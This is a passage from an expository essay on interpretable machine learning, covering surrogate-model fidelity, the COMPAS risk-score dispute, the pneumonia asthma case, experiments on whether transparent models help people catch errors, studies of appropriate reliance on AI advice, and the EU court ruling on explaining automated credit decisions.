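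A surrogate for a model that predicts numbers can fit the model's outputs closely and still miss what makes it more accurate than simpler models. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, used R² to measure how well linear surrogates fit the outputs of neural networks. Some surrogates had high fidelity but none of the networks' advantage over simpler models, and several predicted the true outcomes less well than linear models trained directly on the data. This can happen if a network follows a straight line over most of its range and its advantage comes from a few bends. A linear surrogate can then match nearly all of the variation in the network's outputs without capturing the bends.

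The person who runs the surrogate makes mistakes as well. If she runs it correctly with probability h and its fidelity is φ, she predicts a yes-or-no black box correctly with probability

hφ + (1 − h)(1 − φ)

The second term covers cases where her mistake cancels the surrogate's. For example, if h = 0.77, the share of crowd workers who ran a small tree correctly, and φ = 0.90, the result is 0.693 + 0.023, or about 72%. The formula assumes that her mistakes are independent of the surrogate's. Without that assumption, the figure could be from 67% to 87%.

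### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that a surrogate can't be completely faithful to a black box, because it would then equal the original and nobody would need the original. Exact surrogates exist, such as the single tree that reproduces a random forest. But if that tree is small, it can replace the forest, and if it is huge, nobody can read it. The objection therefore holds for most surrogates that a person would want to run.

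A surrogate with 90% fidelity gives a wrong explanation in one case out of ten, and its reader can't tell which. Rudin concludes that the reader can't know whether to trust the explanation or the black box. The black box may be sound in the cases where the surrogate fails, but the surrogate provides no evidence of that.

Rudin is more concerned that two models can give almost the same outputs using different features. Suppose a black box predicts new arrests from age and criminal history. In the data Rudin has studied, both correlate with race, so a surrogate could predict the black box's outputs fairly well from race. Its explanation might then be that a defendant is high-risk because he is black. That would describe a pattern in the predictions but misstate how the black box made them. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

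### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, rates defendants from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. It calculates a raw score from the defendant's age and questionnaire answers, then adjusts it to the local population. COMPAS doesn't use race explicitly, but people dispute whether its scores depend on race indirectly, through inputs that correlate with it.

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and in effect fitted a surrogate to them. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicts who received a score of 5 or more. Under the published weights, a white man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new offence in the following two years has an 18% chance of such a score. A black man of the same age and record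 has a 26% chance, which is 45% higher. ProPublica presented this difference as the effect of race, separate from criminal history, age and gender. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply in a journal of the US courts, concludes that ProPublica relied on faulty statistics and failed to show that COMPAS is racially biased.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the formula. The company's guide describes the score as a weighted sum in which each year of age has the same effect. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history, would form a straight line on a chart, but they form a curve. For the general score, each extra year lowers the raw score by 0.056 up to about age 33 and by only 0.021 after 50.

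The researchers subtracted this age effect and trained four kinds of model to predict what remained, each with and without race. Leaving race out increased the typical error by only 2% to 3%, so every surrogate that used race had a counterpart that didn't use it and was almost as faithful. They conclude that an accurate surrogate that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS depends on race. They hypothesize that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, among people of the same age and criminal history.

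They also criticise ProPublica for assuming a linear effect of age, but the published regression uses three age bands. The bands have a similar weakness, because the regression treats everyone between 25 and 45 alike, while the raw score falls by about 0.8 over that range on the reconstructed curve. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so the weight on race may include part of the effect of age.

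The reconstruction also has gaps, because the researchers had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use. They acknowledge that outsiders can't verify their hypotheses. The company replied that the formula in its guide was only an informal description. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) takes this reply as a sign that COMPAS does transform age.

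Even the number of inputs to COMPAS is in dispute. Critics often cite the 137 items that its owner, Equivant, collects, but Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* puts the number of inputs to the risk assessment at six. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 items behind the violence score. The figures may be compatible, because the formula combines groups of answers into subscales.

### Many surrogates for one score

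Equally faithful surrogates may disagree about which features matter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measured how far they can disagree, using the COMPAS violence scores of 3,373 defendants. Within a flexible class of models, they considered every surrogate whose error was at most about 10% above that of a reference surrogate. These surrogates form a Rashomon set, but for predicting the COMPAS score instead of the true outcome.

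They then calculated how much a surrogate's error would grow if someone scrambled certain features across defendants:

reliance = error with the features scrambled / error with the features intact

A reliance of 1 means that the surrogate predicts equally well without the features in question. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56 across the set. Reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. An analyst who fitted only one surrogate could therefore have found no reliance on race and sex, or quite a lot. But every surrogate in the set relied more on the second group than any did on race and sex, although the two ranges overlap slightly after allowing for sampling error.

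To apply these ranges to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that at least one surrogate in the set relies on the features as much as COMPAS does. That is weaker than assuming that a particular surrogate has the right form, but outsiders can't check it either.

### An audit with a transparent copy

Tan, Caruana and colleagues audited COMPAS and three other risk scores with additive models in *Distill-and-Compare* (2017). For each score they trained two models on the same features, one to imitate the score and one to predict the true outcomes. Subtracting one model's curves from the other's shows where the score assigns more or less risk than the outcomes justify.

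"Distill-and-Compare" first tested surrogates on scores whose workings were partly known. One was a rule for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in clothing. Trained on 126,457 stops with 40 features, the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature zero. Another was a Chicago police score. Given 16 features, the surrogate put weight only on the eight that the police said they used, which didn't include race or sex. A surrogate can therefore identify the right features if it has a suitable form and all the inputs.

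COMPAS was harder to imitate. The surrogate's typical error was about 2 points on the ten-point scale, which would mean an R² of only about 0.5 if the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10. A random forest did no better, and adding data on another 3,000 defendants reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, so the error probably wasn't due to the surrogate's simplicity or a shortage of data.

Tan and colleagues tested for missing inputs by comparing the errors of a model of the scores with those of a model of the outcomes. If COMPAS uses a predictive feature that the auditors lack, both models should do badly on the same people. The correlation between their errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores, which suggests that ProPublica's data lack something important.

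According to the surrogate, COMPAS assigned more risk to black defendants, and less to white defendants, than the outcomes justified. Tan and colleagues warn that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination. Rudin and colleagues think an additive model is probably the right form for COMPAS but object that the missing inputs could distort its curves. If young people tend to give different answers to a question the auditors never saw, the surrogate's age curve will include part of the effect of those answers. The same could happen with race. The auditors found a racial difference that the available features don't explain, but they couldn't identify its cause.

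A naturally interpretable model would avoid much of this dispute. Rudin gives an example of one that is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Anyone can see that the model doesn't use race as an input, and can then debate whether it should use prior offences.

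### Same behaviour, different mechanism

Even perfect fidelity wouldn't show how a model works. The loan tree from the beginning has three yes-or-no questions, so a lookup table with eight rows could store the decision for every combination of answers. The table would match the tree on every applicant without following any rule about debts or late payments. An auditor who saw only inputs and outputs couldn't tell which of the two the bank was using.

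In principle, a lookup table can produce any behaviour over a finite set of inputs. With 40 yes-or-no features, the table would need about a trillion rows, so an auditor could often rule it out because the program is too small to contain it. To do that, she has to know the program's size as well as its behaviour.

Unequal results don't show how a model works either. Rudin and colleagues built a model that uses only a defendant's age, and it was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, which compares error rates. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. A gap like this can matter whatever its cause, but it doesn't show that a model uses race.

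Auditors can learn more if they can run the model on inputs of their choice. If they change one field of an application and the output changes, they know the output depends on that field. The researchers who studied COMPAS had access only to recorded scores. With such records, researchers can't separate the effects of features that always vary together, however many cases there are.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how agreeing on answers differs from agreeing on what drives them. They compared 11 language models in pairs, treating one as a surrogate for the other, although nobody had trained it to be one. The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, the researchers recorded the model's log-odds of answering yes, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed.

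The measure of agreement was r², the squared correlation, which is 1 if one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's. The median r² was 0.72 for the log-odds and 0.45 for the changes after a deletion. Every pair of models agreed less on the effects of deletions than on the answers. A surrogate that predicts another model's answer well may therefore predict poorly how that answer would change if the passage were different.

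The models also agreed on answers partly because they were both right. For one pair, r² was 0.66 over all questions, but when the questions were split by whether the true answer was yes or no, it was only 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. When both models answered correctly, they could agree more on the effects of deletions than on their confidence. An auditor who tests a surrogate mainly on easy cases can therefore get a high fidelity score that reflects the task more than the model.

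Researchers have shown that high-fidelity surrogates can mislead the people who use them, and that a surrogate can make an unfair model look fair.

### Finding out where a surrogate is reliable

If a surrogate tree disagrees with the original model on a tenth of inputs, the overall fidelity figure doesn't show which tenth. One way to address this is to report fidelity separately for each leaf of the tree. But these estimates are usually too high when they are computed on the tree's training inputs.

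Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, train the network and the tree on two thirds of the training data and use the remaining third as calibration cases to correct the estimates. For a new case, their method estimates the probability that the network would output yes, first supposing that it does and then supposing that it doesn't. The two results form an interval, which is narrow when there are many similar calibration cases, because one extra case hardly changes the estimate, and wide when there are few.

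In one example, a network with 91,456 parameters predicted whether a molecule blocks an enzyme that breaks down drugs. The data covered 12,665 molecules, with ten properties for each. The network was right 76.4% of the time and the extracted tree 71.8%. Some of the tree's end points almost certainly matched the network, while others had low fidelity or wide intervals. A chemist could use the matching end points to understand the network's predictions and ignore the others. In tests on 25 further datasets, the estimates were well calibrated, meaning that when the method estimated 90% fidelity, the tree and the network agreed about 90% of the time.

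This answers part of Rudin's objection, since the reader now knows which explanations to doubt. But the fidelity at an end point is still an average over everyone who reaches it. If 1,000 applicants reach it and the fidelity is 95%, the 50 disagreements could again all involve the self-employed.

Calibration also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. Suppose a surrogate has 99% fidelity for employees, who make up 90% of applicants, and 59% for the self-employed. Its overall fidelity is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. If the self-employed become 40% of applicants, overall fidelity falls to 83%, although neither model has changed. An auditor can prepare for this by testing the surrogate on groups that are rare now but may become common.

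A person can also test a surrogate on slightly altered cases. *ExplainReduce* (2025) replaces a single global surrogate with a small set of local models, and measures how badly each one predicts the black box's outputs for a case's nearest neighbours. This matters to an applicant who wants to know what would happen if she earned a little more, because a local model can match the decision she received and still be wrong about the one she would get with a higher income.

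An auditor who knows where the surrogate is unreliable can have it abstain there. In the example above, it would answer only for employees, with 99% fidelity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a related design that combines a readable model with a black-box component and an explicit rule for which cases go to the black box. If the readable model makes its own decisions, its explanations of them are exact. But abstaining leaves some people without an explanation, and they may be the ones with the most reason to ask for one.

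### What mathematics can guarantee

Random testing can put an upper bound on how often two models disagree. If an auditor draws 3,000 cases at random and finds no disagreement, she can be 95% confident that the models disagree on fewer than 0.1% of such cases. At a bank that makes a million decisions a year, the models could still disagree on nearly 1,000 of them, and those could all involve the same group of people.

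Some methods guarantee agreement on every input instead. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* calls a surrogate g faithful to a model h if g(x) = h(x) for all x in the domain of interest. This domain can be smaller than the set of all possible inputs. For example, an auditor might require exact agreement only for applicants under 25, which may allow a much smaller tree.

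Exact agreement is easy to check when both models are trees. A program compares each end point of one tree with each end point of the other. If some applicant could reach both and the answers differ, the trees aren't equivalent. For trees with 8 and 12 end points, this takes 96 comparisons. An auditor who has extracted two trees that look different can use this check to find out whether they make the same decisions, but she can't use it to compare a tree with a neural network.

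Chlenski and colleagues derive a limit on what agreement can prove about a model's internal workings. Suppose one language model's internal representation is a linear transformation of another's, and the transformation preserves the direction that determines whether the answer is yes or no. The two models' log-odds are then proportional, so r² is 1. A low r² therefore rules out this match, though not looser resemblances. A high r² doesn't prove the match, because models with different internal workings can give the same answers.

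### When predicting the output is enough

For some purposes, nobody needs to know how the black box works. A bank manager who wants to estimate how many applicants will be refused next month needs only a surrogate that is right on average for the applicants she expects. Rudin accepts that summaries of predictions can be useful, as long as people don't mistake them for explanations.

Tan and colleagues argue that an audit for bias can also focus on the model's behaviour. A lender may leave race out of its model and still treat racial groups differently, because income, education and other features carry some of the same information. They therefore include race among the surrogate's inputs even if the black box doesn't have it. If the surrogate uses race to predict the scores, the auditor has found a difference between groups that the other features in her data don't account for. The lender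 should investigate that difference, even though the surrogate is wrong about the black box's inputs.

A person contesting a single decision needs more than approximate agreement with the original model. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after a mistake in the information behind his COMPAS score. He found the mistake but couldn't show that it had affected the score, because he didn't have the formula. A surrogate with a typical error of 2 points wouldn't have helped him much. If correcting the mistake lowered the surrogate's score by 1 point, the real score might have fallen by 3 points or stayed the same.

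## How being able to predict a model bears on trust

A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is predictable, but nobody should trust it. Whether being able to predict a model gives someone any reason to trust it depends on what they mean by trust and how they use their understanding of it.

### Senses of trust

A loan officer who trusts her bank's model may expect it to be right most of the time, may merely feel at ease with it, or may be willing to let it decide without checking. Lipton points out that a person can have one of these attitudes without the others. People may feel more comfortable with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. They may also trust a model's accuracy but not its effects. For example, a crime forecast could be accurate and still lead police to keep sending officers to neighbourhoods they already patrol too heavily.

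The officer needs to know which cases the model gets wrong, not just how many, before she lets it decide alone. Suppose she and the model each make mistakes on 10% of applications. If they are wrong on the same applications, the bank loses nothing by leaving the decisions to the model. If they are wrong on different ones, she could in principle catch all of the model's mistakes, but only if she can tell when it is wrong.

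A person's reliance on a model is warranted if she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Researchers usually call this appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured it. The paper treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, since a person can have one without the other. She may distrust a system that her job requires her to use, or trust one highly just because it tends to agree with her.

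Ten of the 22 studies use a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. A person first decides alone, then sees the model's advice and decides again. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which she switches to the right answer when her first answer was wrong and the model's was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which she keeps her first answer when it was right and the model's was wrong.

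Suppose the officer is wrong and the model right on 20 applications, and she switches to the model's answer on 12 of them, a score of 60%. On 10 others she is right and the model wrong, and she keeps her answer on 7, a score of 70%. If she always followed the model, her scores would be 100% and 0%. If she followed it on a random 60% of disagreements, they would be about 60% and 40%. The two scores add up to about 100% for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad. Hers add up to 130%, so she can tell the difference to some extent.

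### When measured accuracy isn't enough

Lipton argues that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is demonstrably trustworthy, and making it interpretable for the sake of trust serves no purpose. For example, a bank that has tested its model on 50,000 past loans knows the error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, and reading the model wouldn't make that figure more precise.

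I think we should accept this for average performance on cases like those in the test, but the test leaves out conditions that past records don't cover. Lipton gives the example of credit scores, which borrowers can raise by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This improves their debt ratio but doesn't make them more able to repay. If few borrowers did this in the past, the test won't reveal the problem. Someone who reads the formula can see that a higher limit earns points, and can guess that borrowers will ask for one once they find out.

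You also can't tell from an error rate whether the model received the right inputs in a particular case. If a clerk types $25,000 instead of $52,000, even an excellent model may refuse a good applicant. With a points score, the applicant can redo the calculation in under a minute and find the mistake.

She may also want to contest the decision. Lipton suggests that an explanation helps with this only if it rests on claims that could turn out to be false, and if the decision can be changed when they do. The explanation "your debts exceed 40% of your income" gives her something to dispute, unlike "the model is right 95% of the time".

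Understanding a model better should sometimes lower a person's trust in it. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a system for evaluating teachers that rated one teacher very differently from one year to the next. The system used only students' test scores. School administrators who knew that could have given its ratings less weight.

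A tester can find some of these problems in a black box by running it on invented inputs, but only if she thinks of the right ones. Researchers studying pneumonia patients in the 1990s decided they couldn't count on thinking of them.

### The pneumonia model

The study tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers nevertheless considered the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

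Another program in the study learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

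The rule was dangerous in the same way as the pattern in the diabetes forest. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit might send asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept their risk low.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive.

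Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with an additive model that included pairwise terms. The dataset had 46 features and covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. On the 4,352 patients held back for testing, the model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The original networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the additive model roughly matched them.

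It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but this time the pattern was visible on a graph. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the model by either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions as a whole. Suppose the asthma term is −0.3 on the log-odds scale for a patient with asthma, and the patient's other terms give a risk of 10%. The predicted risk is then 7.6%. Deleting the term returns it to 10%, and changing the term to +0.3 raises it to 13%.

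The graphs showed other suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, nobody noticed the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-learning program hadn't produced a rule about it. The strange shape of the heart-rate graph led to the discovery that the records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of zero and nobody a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently, hospital staff or the people who prepared the data had coded every normal heart rate as zero.

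Testing for accuracy would not have exposed the asthma problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model scored better if it gave asthma patients a low risk. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, which presumably wants to forecast outcomes under the usual care. The model needs repair only if doctors will use it to decide on treatment. The asthma case is a strong answer to Lipton's challenge, and Lipton also uses it to show how deploying a model can invalidate the model.

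But the case supports decomposability more than simulatability, because the researchers found the problem by reading the model's 56 terms one at a time. They also needed medical knowledge. A reader who didn't know that asthma is dangerous would have seen nothing wrong, and everyone could have missed a harmful pattern that looked plausible. The data also couldn't show how far to raise the asthma term, because they contained few asthma patients who had gone without intensive treatment, so an expert has to decide.

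### Predicting apartment prices with an open or hidden model

The pneumonia researchers examined a model before anyone used it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues instead studied people using a model to make decisions one at a time, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and registered their hypotheses before each one.

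Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. They always saw eight facts about each apartment, including its size, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway. One version of the model used only two of them:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version used all eight features. For both the two-feature and the eight-feature version, some people saw the formula and others saw only the prediction, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. The researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose typical apartments on which both versions agreed, so any difference on those apartments between the groups with a model came from how the model looked.

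In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and learned their real prices. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten of these were typical, and the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula overprices such apartments because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. One of the two, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives $1,516,000.

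The table summarises the main results. A *p* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups didn't really differ.

| Experiment | People | Predicting the model: open two-feature version against the others | Following the model on typical apartments: open two-feature against hidden eight-feature | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment: open against hidden |
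|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.5) | Worse (p = 0.003) |
| 2. Prices a tenth as high | 750 | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.63) | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 3. Own estimates first | 1,000 | Not tested | No significant difference (p = 0.38) | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4. No warning | 397 | Not tested | Not tested | Worse (p < 0.001) |
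| 4. Warning about unusual apartments | 403 | Not tested | Not tested | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The open two-feature model was clearly the easiest to predict. In the first experiment, its advantage over the other versions was about 12 standard errors. But people didn't follow it any more closely than they followed the hidden eight-feature model. On typical apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the model itself, so on average they would have done better to copy its predictions.

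People should have departed from the model on the three-bathroom apartment, but those who could see the formula departed from it less. The results for the two-bathroom apartment were less clear. The distance between people's estimates and the model's prediction didn't differ significantly between the open and hidden versions, but the estimates of people with an open version were further from the real price. People without a model did better on this apartment than people with one.

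In the first experiment, people were more confident in the open two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence wasn't significant in the second experiment, which used lower prices in case New York's had confused people.

### Why openness made errors harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations, information overload and anchoring. With information overload, people who are busy with the numbers in a formula may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. With anchoring, people's later estimates shift towards an earlier number. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they estimated the price. Those who knew the formula correctly guessed that the prediction would be high. Those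 who didn't know it apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed low, which gave them a better starting point for their own estimate. If anchoring explains the result, being able to predict the model contributed to the error.

The third experiment changed the starting point. People estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. Openness no longer made a significant difference to how well they corrected the errors. The researchers also measured the weight people gave to the model's advice:

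weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

This measure of trust is 1 if a person adopts the model's prediction and 0.5 if she moves halfway from her first estimate to the prediction. If she first estimates $800,000, the model predicts $1 million and she settles on $850,000, the measure is 0.25. The open two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model didn't differ significantly on this measure either. It also didn't matter whether the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a model or to a human expert.

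In a pilot for this experiment, people gave a first estimate for each apartment just before they saw the model's prediction for it. Those with the open two-feature model gave first estimates closer to its predictions, probably because they had picked up the formula from earlier apartments. A person who learns to predict a model may therefore start to make similar judgments herself, which helps when the model is right but makes her a less independent check on it.

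In the fourth experiment, participants did not guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. The researchers used only the two-feature model and warned half the participants, in red text, that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the open model again corrected the error less. The warning made everyone correct more, and openness then made no significant difference. The same was true of a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, though the result with the warning was less clear (p = 0.10).

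So anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation, because the harm appeared without it. The warning's success fits information overload, but I don't think it proves that overload was the cause. The two-feature formula has only three numbers, which is not many to take in. If overload were the main cause, the eight-feature formula should also have made errors much harder to catch, yet the researchers left it out of the last experiment because the number of features seemed to have little effect on catching errors. Another possibility, which a warning could also counteract, is that the formula made a bad price look justified, because three bathrooms at $350,000 each do come to more than a million dollars. Before the first experiment, the researchers had considered that people might follow a model more if they understood how it reached its prediction.

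There is better evidence that a long formula hurts in other ways. In the first two experiments, people with the open eight-feature model were the worst at predicting it, followed it least closely on typical apartments and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result was the same both times.

These results come from lay people using one kind of model on one task. Participants received a flat payment, with no bonus for accuracy. Those with the two-feature model could also see six facts that it ignored, so they may have thought it too crude. The eight-feature model subtracted money for extra rooms, which may have looked like a mistake. Results might differ for decision trees or for people who know the property market.

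The experiments are consistent with the pneumonia case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's formula, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and used this to design apartments the model would misprice. They say that this would have been harder with a black box. Displaying the formula helped people find faults in the model but hindered them when they were trying to price an apartment. The researchers suggest hiding the formula until a user asks for it, having people make their own estimates first, and training a second model to flag unusual cases.

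### Newer studies, including studies of experts

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested how willing people are to hand over decisions to a model. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, and paid a bonus for accuracy. The model was additive, with six features and an average error of about 80 bikes. Half the participants saw its curves. Among the 180 people who had to choose once, in advance, whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the curves chose to use it, compared with 60.2% of those who hadn't, a difference well within chance. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising use from 51.1% to 73.9%.

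People who had seen the curves had an average error of 109 bikes, compared with 116 for the others. This difference wasn't significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. They also showed the curves only once and didn't check whether participants studied them.

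Other recent studies give people a reason for each piece of advice instead of a model they could run. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which they overruled wrong advice didn't change significantly (40.0% to 37.7%). The combined score for appropriate reliance still rose by two to four percentage points, but according to the paper, this doesn't establish that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

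Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results across their 22 studies. Explanations based on examples or on important features generally had no effect on appropriate reliance, and several studies reported that explanations made people rely on the system too much. Methods that made people think for themselves did better. One example is cognitive forcing, which prompts people to work on a problem before they accept advice. This fits the third apartment experiment, where people made their own estimates first. But 20 of the 22 studies used lay people, and seven only simulated the AI system.

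Some experts are better at judging when to rely on a model's advice. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which transparent algorithms helped experts both follow accurate recommendations and reject inaccurate ones. This is the clearest evidence here that transparency can make reliance on a model more warranted. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis, in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians were more resistant.

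Expertise isn't always enough to judge a model's advice, though. The same paper concludes from earlier research that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Advice and explanations from a model that was biased, deliberately or otherwise, lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

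*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both sides of reliance in 46 physicians. With help from a language model, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance were both about 64%, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. The researchers then compared answers with and without a supporting citation:

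| | Without citation | With citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after an initial mistake | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted wrong advice after an initial right answer | 92% | 35% |

The citations mostly made physicians more willing to follow the model, whether or not it was right. The two rates add up to 126% without a citation and 112% with one, so physicians were worse at telling good advice from bad when the answer had a citation. The overall figures imply that, when physician and model disagreed, roughly 70% of the correct advice had a citation, compared with about 48% of the wrong advice, so physicians had some reason to pay attention to citations. But they seem to have treated a citation as much stronger evidence than it was.

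None of these studies of experts tested whether participants could predict the model. They show that giving people reasons can increase reliance without making it more warranted, but they did not examine what happens when a doctor has a short points score and enough practice to know where it fails.

### What the law requires

A person who wants to contest a model's decision needs to understand what the model did, but doesn't need to rely on it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what that information has to convey in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

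A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought that she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other people's scores to check the calculation against.

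The Court of Justice ruled that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. She needs this to express her view and challenge the decision. A complex formula isn't enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the model doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. If the company believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

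For a credit score, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach report that Wachter and colleagues had argued for this kind of explanation in 2018. In the loan tree example, the bank could tell a refused applicant that it would have approved her if her debt payments had been at most 40% of her income, but this would give her only local knowledge of the model.

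The ruling therefore doesn't require a model that a person can run by hand. A short points score would make compliance easier, since it may be concise enough to serve as the explanation. A bank that explains a black box through a surrogate takes a greater risk, because the court requires it to explain the procedure "actually applied", and a surrogate may reach the same decision through a different procedure.

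## Predicting and imitating large language models

A bank that used a large language model to judge applicants would find it hard to explain the procedure it had actually applied. Such a model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, a person doing one multiplication per second would need about 250 years to work out the first token of an answer.

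A global surrogate doesn't work directly either. A decision tree, for example, needs a list of features to split on and a limited set of outputs for its leaves, but a prompt has no fixed features and the answer can be any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, so no sample can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

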